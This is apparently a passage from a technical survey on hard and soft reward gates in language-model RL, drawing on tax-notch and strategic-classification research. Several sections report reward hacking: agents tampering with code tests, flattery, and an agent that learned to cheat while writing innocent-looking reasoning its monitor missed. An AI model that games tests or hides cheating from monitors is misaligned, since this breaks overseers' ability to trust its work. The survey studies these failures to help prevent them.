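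A policy can also learn very little from a gate whose rejections are almost always correct, if the gate misses most wrong answers. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports on a language model that checked its own answers to olympiad problems. Nearly every answer it rejected was wrong, but it rejected only 9–13% of the wrong answers, so J could not have been above 0.13. Public tests for code caught 82–91% of failures.

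On hard prompts, a strict gate can recreate the cold start, as Verma warns. Discarding groups that carry no signal can also change what the policy trains on. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) mixed 70% prompts scored by a judge model with 30% pass/fail prompts. Dynamic sampling discarded 35–49% of the pass/fail groups and none of the judge-scored ones. If the trainer didn't replace the discarded groups with others of the same type, the pass/fail share fell from 30% to around 20%. The mixed run failed, although the judge had other problems too.

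There is little evidence about which kind of error does more harm in training. In *JURY-RL* (2026), a model's most common answer becomes the candidate, and a Lean proof has to confirm it. Allowing 16 attempts at the proof instead of one raised the share of correct answers confirmed from about 30% to nearly 90%, while precision stayed near 85%. Final accuracy was about the same, so the many false blocks with one attempt did little harm. *JURY-RL* attributes this to the high precision, but precision barely changed, so the result doesn't show how much precision matters.

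*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* compares two judges that differed in precision. Qwen3-8B learned to write code from each, and its peak score on the real unit tests was 0.871 with the more precise judge and 0.704 with the other, which had slightly higher recall. This is weak evidence that false passes are worse than false failures, because there was only one run per judge and the judges' measured precision depended on the policies they had trained.

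### A threshold to leave room for exploration

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, set a threshold with learning in mind. Their method, TARS, trains a small model to reason about whether a request is safe to answer. On harmful prompts, OpenAI's moderation service scores the answer from 0 to 1 for several kinds of harm. If m is the highest of these scores, the reward is

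R = 1 if m < 0.1, and 1 − m otherwise.

For a gate score s = 1 − m, the cutoff is 0.9. The reward jumps by only 0.1 there, and worse failures still earn less below it. The threshold mainly gives all clearly safe answers the same reward. Without it, an answer with m = 0.01 would earn more than one with m = 0.08, and GRPO could magnify that difference into a strong preference for the blandest answer. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues say they chose 0.1 to give the model more freedom to explore.

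Mixing harmless prompts into training, with a separate helpfulness reward, keeps the model from refusing everything; the threshold doesn't. When the model was trained on harmful prompts alone, the reward soon levelled off and the model began to refuse harmless requests as well. Raising the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90% made the model both safer and more likely to refuse. The main experiments don't vary the 0.1 threshold.

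### Tightening a limit to allow for uncertainty

HC-RLHF, the method of Chittepu and colleagues, deals with a different source of error. Training can only estimate a model's average cost from a sample of responses, so the method requires the average plus a margin of K standard deviations to stay within the limit. K depends on the number of responses in the sample and on how often the designer will accept an unsafe model, which Chittepu and colleagues set at 10%. Their formula gives a K of about 0.5 for a sample of 128 responses, roughly what their four GPUs processed at once. If costs have a standard deviation of 6, the average must then fall to −3 to meet a limit of 0.

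After training, a safety test runs the model on 4,000 held-out prompts and calculates an upper confidence bound on its average cost. If the bound is above the limit, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" instead of the model, and the designer can go back to an earlier model. With the same standard deviation of 6, a model needs a margin of only 0.12 to pass. The margin in training is much larger, partly because the optimizer repeatedly checks its progress on the same prompts, which can make the model look safer than it is.

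In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and a limit of 0, every model passed the test, and none was unsafe on a larger set of prompts. If the trials were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, so 30 trials are barely enough to support the 10% target.

For Llama 3.2-3B, a GPT judge compared HC-RLHF's responses with Safe RLHF's on 100 prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's less harmful on 46 prompts and Safe RLHF's less harmful on 29. It rated HC-RLHF's more helpful on 55 and Safe RLHF's more helpful on 30. Tightening a limit can't raise the highest helpfulness achievable within it, so HC-RLHF's advantage in helpfulness probably has another cause, such as its different policy-gradient algorithm.

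The guarantee covers the average score from the learned cost model. It doesn't correct that model's errors or limit how many individual responses are unsafe. It also depends on users' prompts resembling those in the test, but Chittepu and colleagues point out that people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

### Experiments that vary a threshold

Two experiments found that a moderate threshold worked best. *R3S* (2026) trains a model to translate problems as well as solve them. If the model can't solve a problem even in English, a reward of zero for its translation is ambiguous, because the translation may have been fine. A filter therefore admits only problems that the model solves in English often enough. Qwen3-1.7B scored 44.1% with no filter, and 46.6%, 47.4% and 45.3% with thresholds of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The strictest filter made the rewards more reliable but left too few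 problems to train on.

In *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026), the trainer inserts corrections into an agent's attempts and discards any correction that the policy would have been very unlikely to write. Of five cutoffs for how unlikely a correction could be, the middle one worked best. The strictest discarded every correction, and success barely improved. With no cutoff, success improved steadily but reached a lower level than with the middle one.

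A third experiment favoured the strictest gate. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), a model invents problems for itself to solve, and a gate removes the invalid ones. Training remained stable when up to 20% leaked through, but results were best when none did. Training with a strict gate for 150 steps and then allowing a 5% leak didn't help either. A separate filter on difficulty limited the supply of problems, so the leak had little chance to help by adding variety. The strict gate did little harm here because it removed little that the model could have learned from.

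All three gates decide what enters training. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) comes closer to a reward gate, because it reduces the reward when an auditor model suspects an exploit. Making this penalty more severe improved both alignment and usefulness up to a severity of 2 for flattery and padding and 3 for gaming code tests. Beyond that, the penalty began to suppress genuinely good behaviour. Severity only sets how much reward a suspicious output loses, so the experiment doesn't show how suspicious an output should have to be before it is penalised.

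### Raising the cutoff during training

A rising cutoff is meant to help a weak policy start learning by letting some of its early outputs pass, then to require better outputs later. The cost rule doesn't justify raising the cutoff, because under that rule the gate should become more lenient as harmful outputs become rarer.

*Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) trains a model on instructions split over more turns at each level. The model moves up a level when its average reward reaches a set fraction of what it earns when given the whole instruction in one turn. When that fraction was 1, the model stalled at every level. It needed more than 1,000 steps to get through them all, and did so only by overfitting its training data.

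*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026), a study of a simulated humanoid robot, suggests checking each level before training starts. One level required the robot's foot to be in the air for 50% of its swing, but the reference movement the robot was learning from reached only about 30% at that stage. Replaying the reference movement once would have exposed the problem. A similar check for a language model would measure the starting model's pass rate at each planned cutoff, though training might still raise a low rate.

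The same study found a promotion test that was too easy. The test raised the difficulty seven times, at intervals of 41 to 44 training iterations, when the rules allowed a rise about every 41.7 iterations. It never blocked a promotion, so a timer would have done the same job. *Beyond Reward Hacking* recommends recording the number of blocked promotions and treating a schedule with none as untested.

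Thresholds can also follow the policy's own results. *ExpThink* (2026) bases each problem's length threshold on the policy's earlier correct answers, which show that the target is within reach. *Drop the Act* (2026) proposes a filter that discards attempts whose reasoning looks written for show. The filter starts strict and relaxes as the average reward rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The paper only calculates what this schedule would have discarded at three saved checkpoints, and no training run used it.

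### Recalibrating on the policy's own outputs

A designer can check whether a cutoff still fits by labelling outputs from the current policy and estimating p(s) again. Random samples are inefficient once the policy is fairly safe, because 1,000 outputs with a 1% rate of harm contain only about 10 harmful ones. Labelling outputs with scores near the cutoff is more useful. A hundred of them would measure a 10% chance of harm with a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

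*VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) chose its cutoff using 2,000 short clips from policies at six stages of training, from random to fully trained. A cutoff of 0.5 gave the highest balanced accuracy, the average of the gate's accuracy on good and on bad examples. The cutoff that maximizes this average also maximizes J. With the cutoff at 0.5, the agent reached 80% success after about 357,000 steps, compared with 537,000 when the raw score replaced the verdict, though the slower figure varied a lot over its three runs. The model's verdicts determined which experiences the agent replayed, not what reward it earned.

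Trainers can also estimate a checker's errors during training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a simple rule checks answers to mathematics problems, and a small language model rechecks rejected answers as "appeals". The trainer uses the appeals to keep a running estimate of how often the rule rejects correct answers, and corrects the gradient accordingly. This method detects only false rejections, because the language model never reviews answers that pass.

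Meta retrained its reward models on new outputs as Llama 2-Chat improved. Touvron and colleagues considered this crucial for keeping the reward models accurate on the kind of text the policy was producing. But retraining can shift the whole scale of scores, particularly when a model learns from comparisons, so the same cutoff of 0.15 may be stricter or more lenient after each update. The designer then has to reset the cutoff using the new model's scores.

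## Where does exploitation go when the cutoff moves?

Raising the cutoff shifts exploitation towards bad outputs that the gating model scores as clearly good. Fewer bad outputs pass a stricter gate, but the formula for the optimal policy implies that training makes the remaining ones more common if they receive higher quality scores than good outputs do. The claim about which bad outputs remain rests partly on argument, because no published experiment appears to track which outputs pass as a hard cutoff moves.

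### How a 5% leak becomes 50%

In the previous section's Llama 2 example, about 45 unsafe and 893 safe responses passed, so 5% of the passing responses were unsafe. Suppose each unsafe response has a quality score 3β above that of a safe one, perhaps because it answers a dangerous question in full. The best policy weights passing outputs by exp(h/β), which multiplies the weight of the unsafe ones by e³, or about 20. Their share becomes

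45 · 20.1 / (45 · 20.1 + 893) = 50%

With a stricter gate that passes 5 unsafe and 800 safe responses, the unsafe share rises from 0.6% before training to 11% after. The stricter gate is clearly safer, but its error rate before training is more misleading, because the unsafe share grows eighteenfold, compared with about tenfold under the lenient gate.

A stricter cutoff doesn't cap the unsafe share. If the quality gap stays the same and the designer halves β, the factor becomes e⁶, about 400, and the unsafe shares reach 95% and 72%. With a gap of 3β, the unsafe share would have to start below about 1 in 2,000 to end below 1%. Establishing that with 95% confidence would take roughly 6,000 labelled passing responses, none of them unsafe.

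The average quality gap can also understate the problem. If half of the unsafe responses have no advantage and half have an advantage of 6β, the average is still 3β, but their combined weight rises about 200-fold. Unsafe responses would make up 91% of passing responses under the lenient gate.

If bad outputs have no quality advantage, their share of a prompt's passing outputs stays the same. This is the case with a pass/fail reward, because a wrong program that passes the tests gets the same reward as a right one. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training on tests that wrong programs can pass. In 12–14% of the GRPO groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was wrong, so only wrong programs received positive advantage.

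Training changed how often accepted programs were wrong, but mostly not what was wrong with them. For 7 to 10 of the 11 leaks examined, depending on how the results were pooled, the starting model's false passes already contained the same wrong output at least as often as the trained model's did. This is compatible with the formula, because the overall mix can change if some prompts gain more passes than others.

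### Borderline and confident errors

Moving the cutoff changes the kind of errors that occur, as the example from the previous section shows. In that example, 10% of outputs are harmful, and gate scores are normally distributed around −1 for harmful outputs and 1 for good ones. At a lenient cutoff of −1.10, an output that barely passes has a 50% chance of being harmful. The harmful outputs that pass have an average score of −0.26, which corresponds to a 16% chance of harm. These are borderline cases, and their gate scores show that they are doubtful.

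At a strict cutoff of 1.20, every output that passes has at most a 1% chance of harm according to the gating model's score. About one harmful output in the original 1,000 still passes.

Human review is less useful at the strict cutoff. Suppose a person checks every output that passes by less than 0.5. At the lenient cutoff, they would read 53 outputs and find about 20 harmful ones. At the strict cutoff, they would read 162 and find one. The harmful output is still close to the cutoff, but so are many good ones, so a narrow pass is no longer a strong sign of harm.

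Before training, the gating model's confidence is justified because very few outputs with such high scores are harmful. Training can raise the harmful share without changing any output's score. With the same quality advantage of 3β, the harmful share of passing outputs at the strict cutoff rises from 0.4% to 7%. The gating model's uncertainty about each output stays the same, so it doesn't reveal the increase.

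All of this is arithmetic in a simple model. It describes real training only if the gating model's confident errors follow a pattern that a policy can repeat, such as a particular phrasing, and training finds that pattern. A policy would have much less to learn from isolated errors.

Some evidence suggests that training can find such patterns. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) reviews an experiment by Baker and colleagues on coding agents that could earn rewards by tampering with tests. The researchers added a penalty for reasoning that a monitor flagged as cheating. The penalized agent solved more tasks honestly than one trained without the penalty, but it also learned to cheat while writing innocent-looking reasoning. The monitor caught almost none of this disguised cheating, though it had caught nearly all of the cheating by the agent trained without the penalty. The experiment added a penalty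 rather than moving a cutoff, but the exploitation still shifted to a form that the monitor rarely detected.

### Do several judges help?

Disagreement among several gating models might reveal an error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) divides the models' errors into two parts. The shared part shifts the average score, so a policy can exploit it. The other part makes the models disagree but cancels out in the average.

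Suppose an answer deserves a score of 0.2. If three judges give it 0.5, 0.1 and 0, their average is right, and their disagreement shows that some of the scores are off. If all three give it 0.9, the average is badly wrong, with no disagreement to reveal the error. Judges trained on similar data are likely to share errors in this way.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes a more favourable case, in which the policy finds responses that only some judges overrate. The spread of scores can then help detect exploitation. An ensemble therefore helps more when its members share fewer exploitable errors.

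*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* reports that ordinary PPO made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to give in to users who disputed its correct answers, raising the rate from 34.1% to 67.6%. Averaging several reward models held the rate to 49.8%, which removed about half of the increase. On programming tasks, PPO raised the cheating rate from 3.8% to 56.9%, and averaging held it to 40.6%, which removed less than a third of the increase.

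### Auditing the reward model from the inside

The paper's own method, ARA, uses the reward model's internal activations to look for exploits that its score misses. In the first stage, a language model called the Hacker learns to earn high rewards while avoiding detection. A small network called the Auditor learns to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from responses that people preferred. In the second stage, the Auditor is fixed, and an ordinary policy trains on the reward

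R · A^γ

where R is the reward model's score, A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that a response is genuine, and γ sets the severity. This is a soft gate with no cutoff. The experiments used Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on three problems: flattery, padded summaries and cheating on code tests.

In a plot of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to programming tasks, 303 exploits and only 2 genuine responses had reward-model scores above 0.85, so a cutoff there would have let through almost nothing but exploits. These counts depend on which responses were plotted, and the score was the training target, not a separate gate score. They still show that a high score can stop being a sign of quality once a model optimizes it.

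In a separate test, 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits all scored above 0.85. The reward model gave the two groups nearly the same average, 0.91 and 0.89, while the Auditor gave them 0.89 and 0.21. With γ at its best setting for each task, genuine high-reward responses from Llama-3.1-8B kept 78–82% of their reward, and exploits kept 5–7%.

A few exploits could still keep most of their reward despite those averages. If 6% of exploits kept 80% of their reward and the rest kept 1%, the average would be 5.7%. The Auditor misclassified between 4% and 9% of each group, so a split like this is plausible. Training would then favour the few exploits that still earned high reward.

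The results after training suggest that some exploits got through. With ARA, Llama-3.1-8B cheated on 18.4% of programming tasks, far below the 56.9% under ordinary PPO but nearly five times the rate before reinforcement learning. The rate of flattery rose only from 34.1% to 36.4%.

The Auditor's error rates may also be optimistic. They imply that it would rate a random genuine response above a random exploit at least 85% of the time. The paper reports 79–84% elsewhere, so the two sets of results can't come from the same test data.

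Raising γ takes more reward from exploits, but also from good responses to which the Auditor assigns a probability somewhat below 1. Suppose it assigns two genuine responses probabilities of 0.95 and 0.80. At γ = 2, they keep 90% and 64% of their reward. At γ = 6, they keep 74% and 26%, so the gap in probability could outweigh a large difference in quality. This probably explains why raising γ past its best setting suppressed good behaviour. Even at the best settings, gating noticeably changed the ranking of genuine responses, with rank correlations of 0.58–0.75 between rewards before and after.

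Exploitation also spread between tasks. Training the Hacker only to cheat on code raised its rate of flattery from 36.2% to 58.7%, although flattery earned no reward. Auditors did only slightly better than chance when transferred between code and the other two tasks. A gate designed for one exploit may therefore miss others that training produces.

### When a small change switches the whole policy

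If two outputs have nearly the same reward, a small change in reward can determine which one the policy produces. Xu proves that when several actions tie for the highest value, an arbitrarily small change in reward can make an unregularized optimal policy switch from one to another. The best achievable reward barely changes, so a designer watching the reward curve might not notice the switch.

A hard gate can cause such a switch when its cutoff moves. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, equally likely under the reference policy. A good answer has a quality score of 0.70 and a gate score of 0.99. A borderline bad answer has 0.90 and 0.905. A confident error, which is bad but looks safe to the gating model, has 0.89 and 0.98. The table shows how often the best policy gives each answer under a zero-out gate:

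| KL weight β | Cutoff | Good answer | Borderline error | Confident error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.90 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Near 0 | 0.91 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 7% | 49% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 13% | 0% | 87% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 29% | 36% | 35% |
| 1 | 0.91 | 37% | 18% | 45% |

Raising the cutoff by 0.01 blocks the borderline error, and most of its probability goes to the answer with the next-highest reward. With β at 0.1, the total share of bad answers falls only from 93% to 87%. The confident error becomes nearly twice as common, although neither of its scores has changed.

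Regularization makes the policy respond more gradually. Xu shows that with an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, the probability that moves between actions is at most

(largest change in reward) / (2α · (1 − γ))

where α is the weight on the bonus and γ is now the discount factor on future rewards. For a single decision with no future rewards, γ is zero. If α is 0.1, a reward change of 0.01 can then move at most 5% of the probability. A KL penalty has a similar effect. The cost of either is that the policy more often chooses outputs with lower rewards. In the table, a β of 1 leaves the blocked answer with 18% of the probability.

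This guarantee gives little protection when a hard cutoff moves. Moving the cutoff from 0.90 to 0.91 changes the borderline answer's reward by 0.90, so the formula gives an upper limit of 450%, which is too high to rule anything out. Xu also warns that the analysis of multiple rewards fails if their weights depend on the rewards themselves. A hard gate appears to be such a case, because the gate score determines whether the quality score counts.

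Xu tested sensitivity to reward changes by training a 72-billion-parameter model with separate reward models for safety, human values and general prompts. Slightly modifying the safety reward model greatly changed results on several safety and values benchmarks. Removing about 200 ambiguous prompts near the safety boundary also changed the results substantially. But Xu trained one model per condition, so some of the differences could be ordinary variation between runs.

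### What happens when applicants face a higher bar

Research on strategic classification studies people who change their behaviour to pass a test. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game in which an institution publishes a rule for accepting applicants, and each applicant can then change their features at a cost. An applicant the rule would reject makes a change only if acceptance is worth more than the least costly change that would secure it. The institution wants to judge applicants by their original features, so a rule that was accurate before publication can become much less accurate afterwards.

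Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, study what happens when the institution raises its threshold in response. In their model, applicants who adapt move exactly to the threshold, because going further adds to their burden without any benefit. As the threshold rises, the institution's accuracy first improves and then falls, while the burden that qualified applicants would have to bear to be accepted never decreases.

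Suppose applicants' chances of repaying a loan are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and acceptance is worth 1 to each of them. Making their chance look 0.25 higher costs 1, so no one will inflate it by more than that. The burden in the table is the average cost of reaching the threshold for people who would repay, whether or not they incur it.

| Threshold | Lowest true chance accepted | Institution's accuracy | Burden |
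|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 69% | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 75% | 0.56 |
| 1.00 | 0.75 | 69% | 1.33 |

A threshold of 0.75 is the most accurate because only people with at least a 50% chance of repaying can reach it. But it more than triples the burden compared with a threshold of 0.50. Half of the accepted applicants also have to change their features to pass, even though the institution would want to accept them without the change.

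Raising a threshold can burden some groups more than others. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Under a simple model in which each extra point is equally hard for everyone to gain, raising the threshold widened the gap in burden between the two groups.

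For a reward gate, the equivalent burden is the quality that good outputs lose in order to pass. For example, a harmless answer about household chemicals might need to drop useful detail or add unnecessary warnings. The comparison is imperfect because rewriting an answer can actually make it safer, whereas in these models an applicant's true qualification is fixed.

Milli and colleagues also give a reason to raise a threshold gradually. People need time to learn how to game a new rule, so a strict threshold at the start would burden honest applicants before much gaming had begun. The same reasoning could apply to a policy that discovers exploits during training, but they didn't test this.

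Their model includes borderline gaming but no shortcuts to a high score, because they assume that how hard a change is depends only on how much it improves the applicant's apparent chance of success. Hardt and colleagues give an example of such a shortcut. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, but if a school used it for admissions, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. Raising the required number would mostly lead parents to buy more books. A better response is to give less weight to features that are easy to fake, which for a reward gate means changing the gating model instead of the cutoff.

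Hardt and colleagues designed a classifier that accounts for the cost of gaming and tested it on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It outperformed a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the estimated costs were wrong. But they simulated the gaming from a cost model, so the test doesn't show how well the classifier would handle tricks they hadn't anticipated.

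## What does tax research on notches predict for gated rewards?

Studies of notches, which are thresholds where a person's tax bill jumps, predict that a hard gate will leave a gap in the distribution of gate scores just below the cutoff and a pile just above it. They also predict that both will grow with the jump in reward. The same studies found that many people stay on the wrong side of a notch even when moving would clearly benefit them. There appears to be no published test of the prediction on a trained policy.

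### How earning a dollar can cost $600

Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, gives the Saver's Credit as an American example of a notch. The credit reduces the tax of people on modest incomes who save for retirement. A married couple with an income of $30,000 could claim 50% of up to $2,000 in deposits, for a credit of up to $1,000. With an income of $30,001, they could claim only 20%, or up to $400. Earning one more dollar could therefore cost them $600.

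A tax schedule has a kink where its slope changes and a notch where the tax owed jumps. Suppose the tax rate is 10% on income up to 500,000 rupees and 12.5% on anything above that. This schedule has a kink, and earning more always leaves a person with more money. If the 12.5% rate instead applies to all income once it passes 500,000 rupees, the schedule has a notch, and the tax bill jumps from 50,000 to 62,500 rupees.

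Pakistan's income tax had a notch at 500,000 rupees. Earning one more rupee raised a self-employed person's tax by 12,500 rupees and a wage earner's by 5,000.

### The taxpayer who is indifferent

In *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, Kleven and Waseem (2013) modelled how people respond to a notch and applied the model to Pakistani tax records. The work is also a chapter of Waseem's doctoral thesis, *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment*.

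With the rates above, someone who earns 510,000 rupees keeps 446,250. By earning 500,000, the same person would keep 450,000 and work less. Every income between 500,000 and 514,286 has this problem, so economists call the range the dominated region. If the rate rises from t to t + Δt at an income of z*, the width of the region is

Δt · z* / (1 − t − Δt)

Above the dominated region, people keep slightly more money than they would at the cutoff, but they have to work more for it. Whether the extra money is worth the work depends on how easily they adjust their earnings. Kleven and Waseem give each person an ability n and a utility of

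income after tax − n/(1 + 1/η) · (z/n)^(1 + 1/η)

where z is income before tax and the second term is the cost of effort. The elasticity η measures responsiveness. If the share of each extra rupee that people keep rises by 1%, their earnings rise by about η%. Under a single tax rate t, a person with ability n earns n · (1 − t)^η.

When the government introduces the notch, people who were earning slightly more than the cutoff move down to it. The marginal buncher is the highest earner who does so. This person is indifferent between the cutoff and the best income above it. Let x be the marginal buncher's original distance above the cutoff, as a fraction of z*. Setting the two utilities equal and dividing by a common factor gives

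1/(1 + x) − 1/(1 + 1/η) · (1/(1 + x))^(1 + 1/η) = 1/(1 + η) · (1 − Δt/(1 − t))^(1 + η)

The left side is utility at the cutoff, and the right side is utility at the best income above it. The equation has no general solution in closed form, but a computer can solve it for x. For the notch at 500,000 rupees:

| Elasticity η | Marginal buncher's original income | Best income above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
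| Near 0 | 514,300 | 514,300 |
| 0.1 | 545,900 | 544,400 |
| 0.3 | 578,600 | 573,700 |

If η is 0.1 for everyone, all the people who used to earn between 500,000 and 545,900 rupees move to the cutoff, where they form the excess mass. Nobody chooses an income between 500,000 and 544,400, which leaves a hole in the distribution. If the original distribution had 100 people per 1,000 rupees of income, about 4,590 people would move.

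Even people with an elasticity near zero leave the dominated region, because moving gives them more money for less work. Elasticities differ between people, so the hole fills in gradually with distance from the cutoff, and the missing mass is roughly triangular.

### What happened in Pakistan

Kleven and Waseem studied about 4 million tax returns from 2006 to 2009. At every notch they examined for the self-employed, there was a sharp excess of returns just below the notch and fewer than expected above it. The notches were at round numbers, which many people report anyway, so the main estimates leave out anyone who reported an exact multiple of 1,000.

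At the four upper notches, the pile was 1.7 to 5.5 times the height of the estimated no-notch distribution. The missing mass ended about 35,000 to 40,000 rupees above each cutoff, so the most responsive people lowered their reported incomes by about 10%.

Of the people whom the model expected to leave the dominated regions, between 51% and 86% of the self-employed and about 90% of wage earners had stayed. Economists attribute this to frictions, such as the effort of changing one's income or not knowing about the notch. Staying just above one of these notches cost a self-employed person 2.5% of gross income, so for most of them the frictions must have mattered at least as much as that loss.

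Kleven and Waseem estimate that the piles would have been 2 to 7 times larger without frictions. After this correction, the piles were almost the same size at all four notches, so most of the differences between them seem to come from frictions. A small pile can therefore mean that people have little reason to move, or that they have a strong reason but don't act on it.

An earlier draft, *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012), found that people who had filed returns before were less likely to choose dominated incomes, which suggests that part of the friction was ignorance. It also estimated elasticities of only about 0.1 to 0.3 for the self-employed. The piles were large because the incentive at the notches was very strong, even though people's earnings weren't especially responsive.

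### Why kinks produce less bunching

A kink gives people a much weaker reason to bunch. For a small kink, the marginal buncher's response follows a simple formula, which Alosa (2025), in *Bunching Techniques to Identify Threshold Effects*, sets out in a lecture:

x = η · Δt/(1 − t)

With an elasticity η of 0.1 and the same rise in the rate from 10% to 12.5%, the marginal buncher lowers their income by about 1,400 rupees at a kink, compared with 45,900 at the notch. If the elasticity is zero, nobody bunches at a kink.

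Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, found bunching at only two kinks in the American income tax. One was the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low earners, where only the self-employed bunched. The other was the income where people start to owe tax.

A 2008 reform in Pakistan allows a more direct comparison of notches and kinks. It let wage earners choose between the old tax schedule and one with kinks, which in effect replaced each notch with two kinks at different incomes. Kleven and Waseem found that the piles at the old notches disappeared. The new kinks sometimes had small piles, but none was statistically significant.

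Notches don't guarantee bunching either. *Non-Bunching at Kinks and Notches in Cash Transfers* (Bosch, Jongen and colleagues, 2019) examines Dutch benefits.

### A notch that pays

Crossing the cutoff at a reward gate raises the payoff, so outcomes should bunch on the upper side. Slemrod describes similar notches outside taxation. Charities often publish donors' names under titles that depend on the size of the gift, and gifts cluster at the bottom of each bracket. Blood donations in Italy cluster in a similar way where donors receive public recognition for passing a certain number of donations.

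The parts of the tax model correspond to parts of training roughly as follows:

| Tax model | Gated reward |
|---|---|
| Income | Gate score |
| Jump in the tax bill | Jump in reward at the cutoff |
| Ability | How easily the reference policy can answer a prompt and pass |
| High elasticity | Low KL weight β |
| Frictions | Sampling noise and poor exploration |

A gated reward has no dominated region because it jumps up at the threshold instead of down. A taxpayer just above a tax notch can have more money and more leisure by lowering their pre-tax income to the notch. Someone just short of a threshold that pays a bonus has to work more to reach it, so a person with zero elasticity doesn't move, as Kleven and Waseem note. Similarly, a policy incurs a KL penalty for moving its outputs past a gate, so if the jump in reward is small compared with the KL coefficient β, the best policy barely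 moves.

### Predicting the gap and the pile

The KL formula from the earlier section on the best policy can replace the economists' utility function. Suppose a zero-out gate gives a reward of J for every pass, so the gate score and quality don't conflict. Under the reference policy, each prompt's gate scores follow a bell curve. The curves have the same standard deviation, but their centres are spread evenly from prompts that almost always fail to prompts that almost always pass. Before training, the combined distribution is therefore flat around the cutoff.

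For a prompt with a reference pass rate of p, the best policy multiplies the probability of each passing output by

E / (1 + (E − 1) · p), with E = e^(J/β)

It multiplies the probability of each failing output by the same expression with 1 in place of E on top. Outputs exactly at the cutoff come from prompts whose pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging over those pass rates gives the density on each side of the cutoff, relative to the density before training:

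just above = (J/β) / (1 − e^(−J/β))

just below = (J/β) / (e^(J/β) − 1)

The averages need numerical integration further from the cutoff. Distances in the table are in standard deviations of a single prompt's scores, and a value of 1 means no change.

| Position | J/β = 2 | J/β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 below | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| 2 below | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| 1 below | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Just below | 0.31 | 0.03 |
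| Just above | 2.31 | 5.03 |
| 1 above | 1.42 | 1.76 |
| 2 above | 1.10 | 1.14 |

Both the gap and the pile grow when the jump gets larger or the KL weight gets smaller. The gap is deepest at the cutoff and gradually fills in away from it, much like the missing mass in Pakistan. A hinge penalty would change only how steeply the density rises or falls at the cutoff, because the reward does not jump there.

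The marginal buncher corresponds to the prompt that the best policy passes half the time. At J/β = 5, the reference policy's scores on this prompt are centred about 2.5 standard deviations below the cutoff, so it passes only 0.67% of the time.

### A pile without hugging on any prompt

This pile appears even though every pass earns the same reward. It is consistent with the earlier result that a gate alone gives a policy no incentive to stay near the cutoff, because that result concerns a single prompt, and each prompt's passing outputs keep their original proportions here.

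The pile just above the cutoff comes from combining prompts. When a hard prompt's output passes, it usually passes narrowly, because it comes from the thin upper tail of that prompt's scores. Training makes these narrow passes much more common, while easy prompts were already passing. The combined distribution of passing scores therefore shifts towards the cutoff even though each prompt's own passing scores don't, and some of the pile may be answers that used to fail.

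When quality conflicts with the gate score, as when safer answers are less helpful, the policy also has a reason to bring comfortably passing answers down towards the cutoff. These answers add to the pile, so it can be larger than the gap. At a tax notch, the two should be about equal because everyone in the pile comes from the side with the missing mass.

### Frictions and noise

Even the best policy leaves some outputs just below a gate, so these outputs aren't evidence of friction, unlike the taxpayers who remained in the dominated region in Pakistan. At J/β = 2, the density just below the cutoff is still 31% of its original level without any friction.

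Poor exploration should mostly affect the prompts furthest below the cutoff. On a prompt centred one standard deviation below the cutoff, the reference policy passes 16% of the time, so 94% of groups of 16 responses contain a pass. On the prompt that corresponds to the marginal buncher, only about 10% of groups do. Training may therefore clear the area just below the cutoff but leave in place many harder prompts that the formula predicts will move. A short training run would then produce a narrower gap and a smaller pile than the formula predicts.

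Noise in the gate score blurs both. If every output's true score were exactly at the cutoff and the noise were 0.03, as in the earlier examples, only about 68% of the recorded scores would fall within 0.03 of the cutoff. The policy does better by leaving a margin, as it does with a soft gate. No policy could create a sharp edge in the recorded scores, because it doesn't control the noise.

The piles of reported incomes in Pakistan were sharp, which Kleven and Waseem take as evidence that taxpayers who responded to the notches could control their reported incomes precisely. A blurred pile in a policy's scores could come from a noisy gating model or from a policy that can't control its scores precisely.

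### Moving the score or improving the output

Bunching in scores at a threshold doesn't show how the policy reached those scores. Saez notes that a simple model of tax evasion can explain the bunching he found among the self-employed, who may have changed what they reported without changing what they earned. Wage earners in Pakistan had less room to misreport, because employers reported most of their wages. Kleven and Waseem estimate that about two-thirds of their response was a real change in earnings.

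Slemrod gives examples of products that were changed to meet a legal definition in ways that defeated its purpose. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, sellers soon offered a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered seats in the back. In Indonesia, a tax preference for motorcycles led to a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers.

A policy could likewise make an answer safer or only make it look safer to the gating model. Either change would produce the same gap and pile in the scores, so the notch model predicts where scores will fall but can't show whether the answers are safer.

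### Where the comparison breaks down

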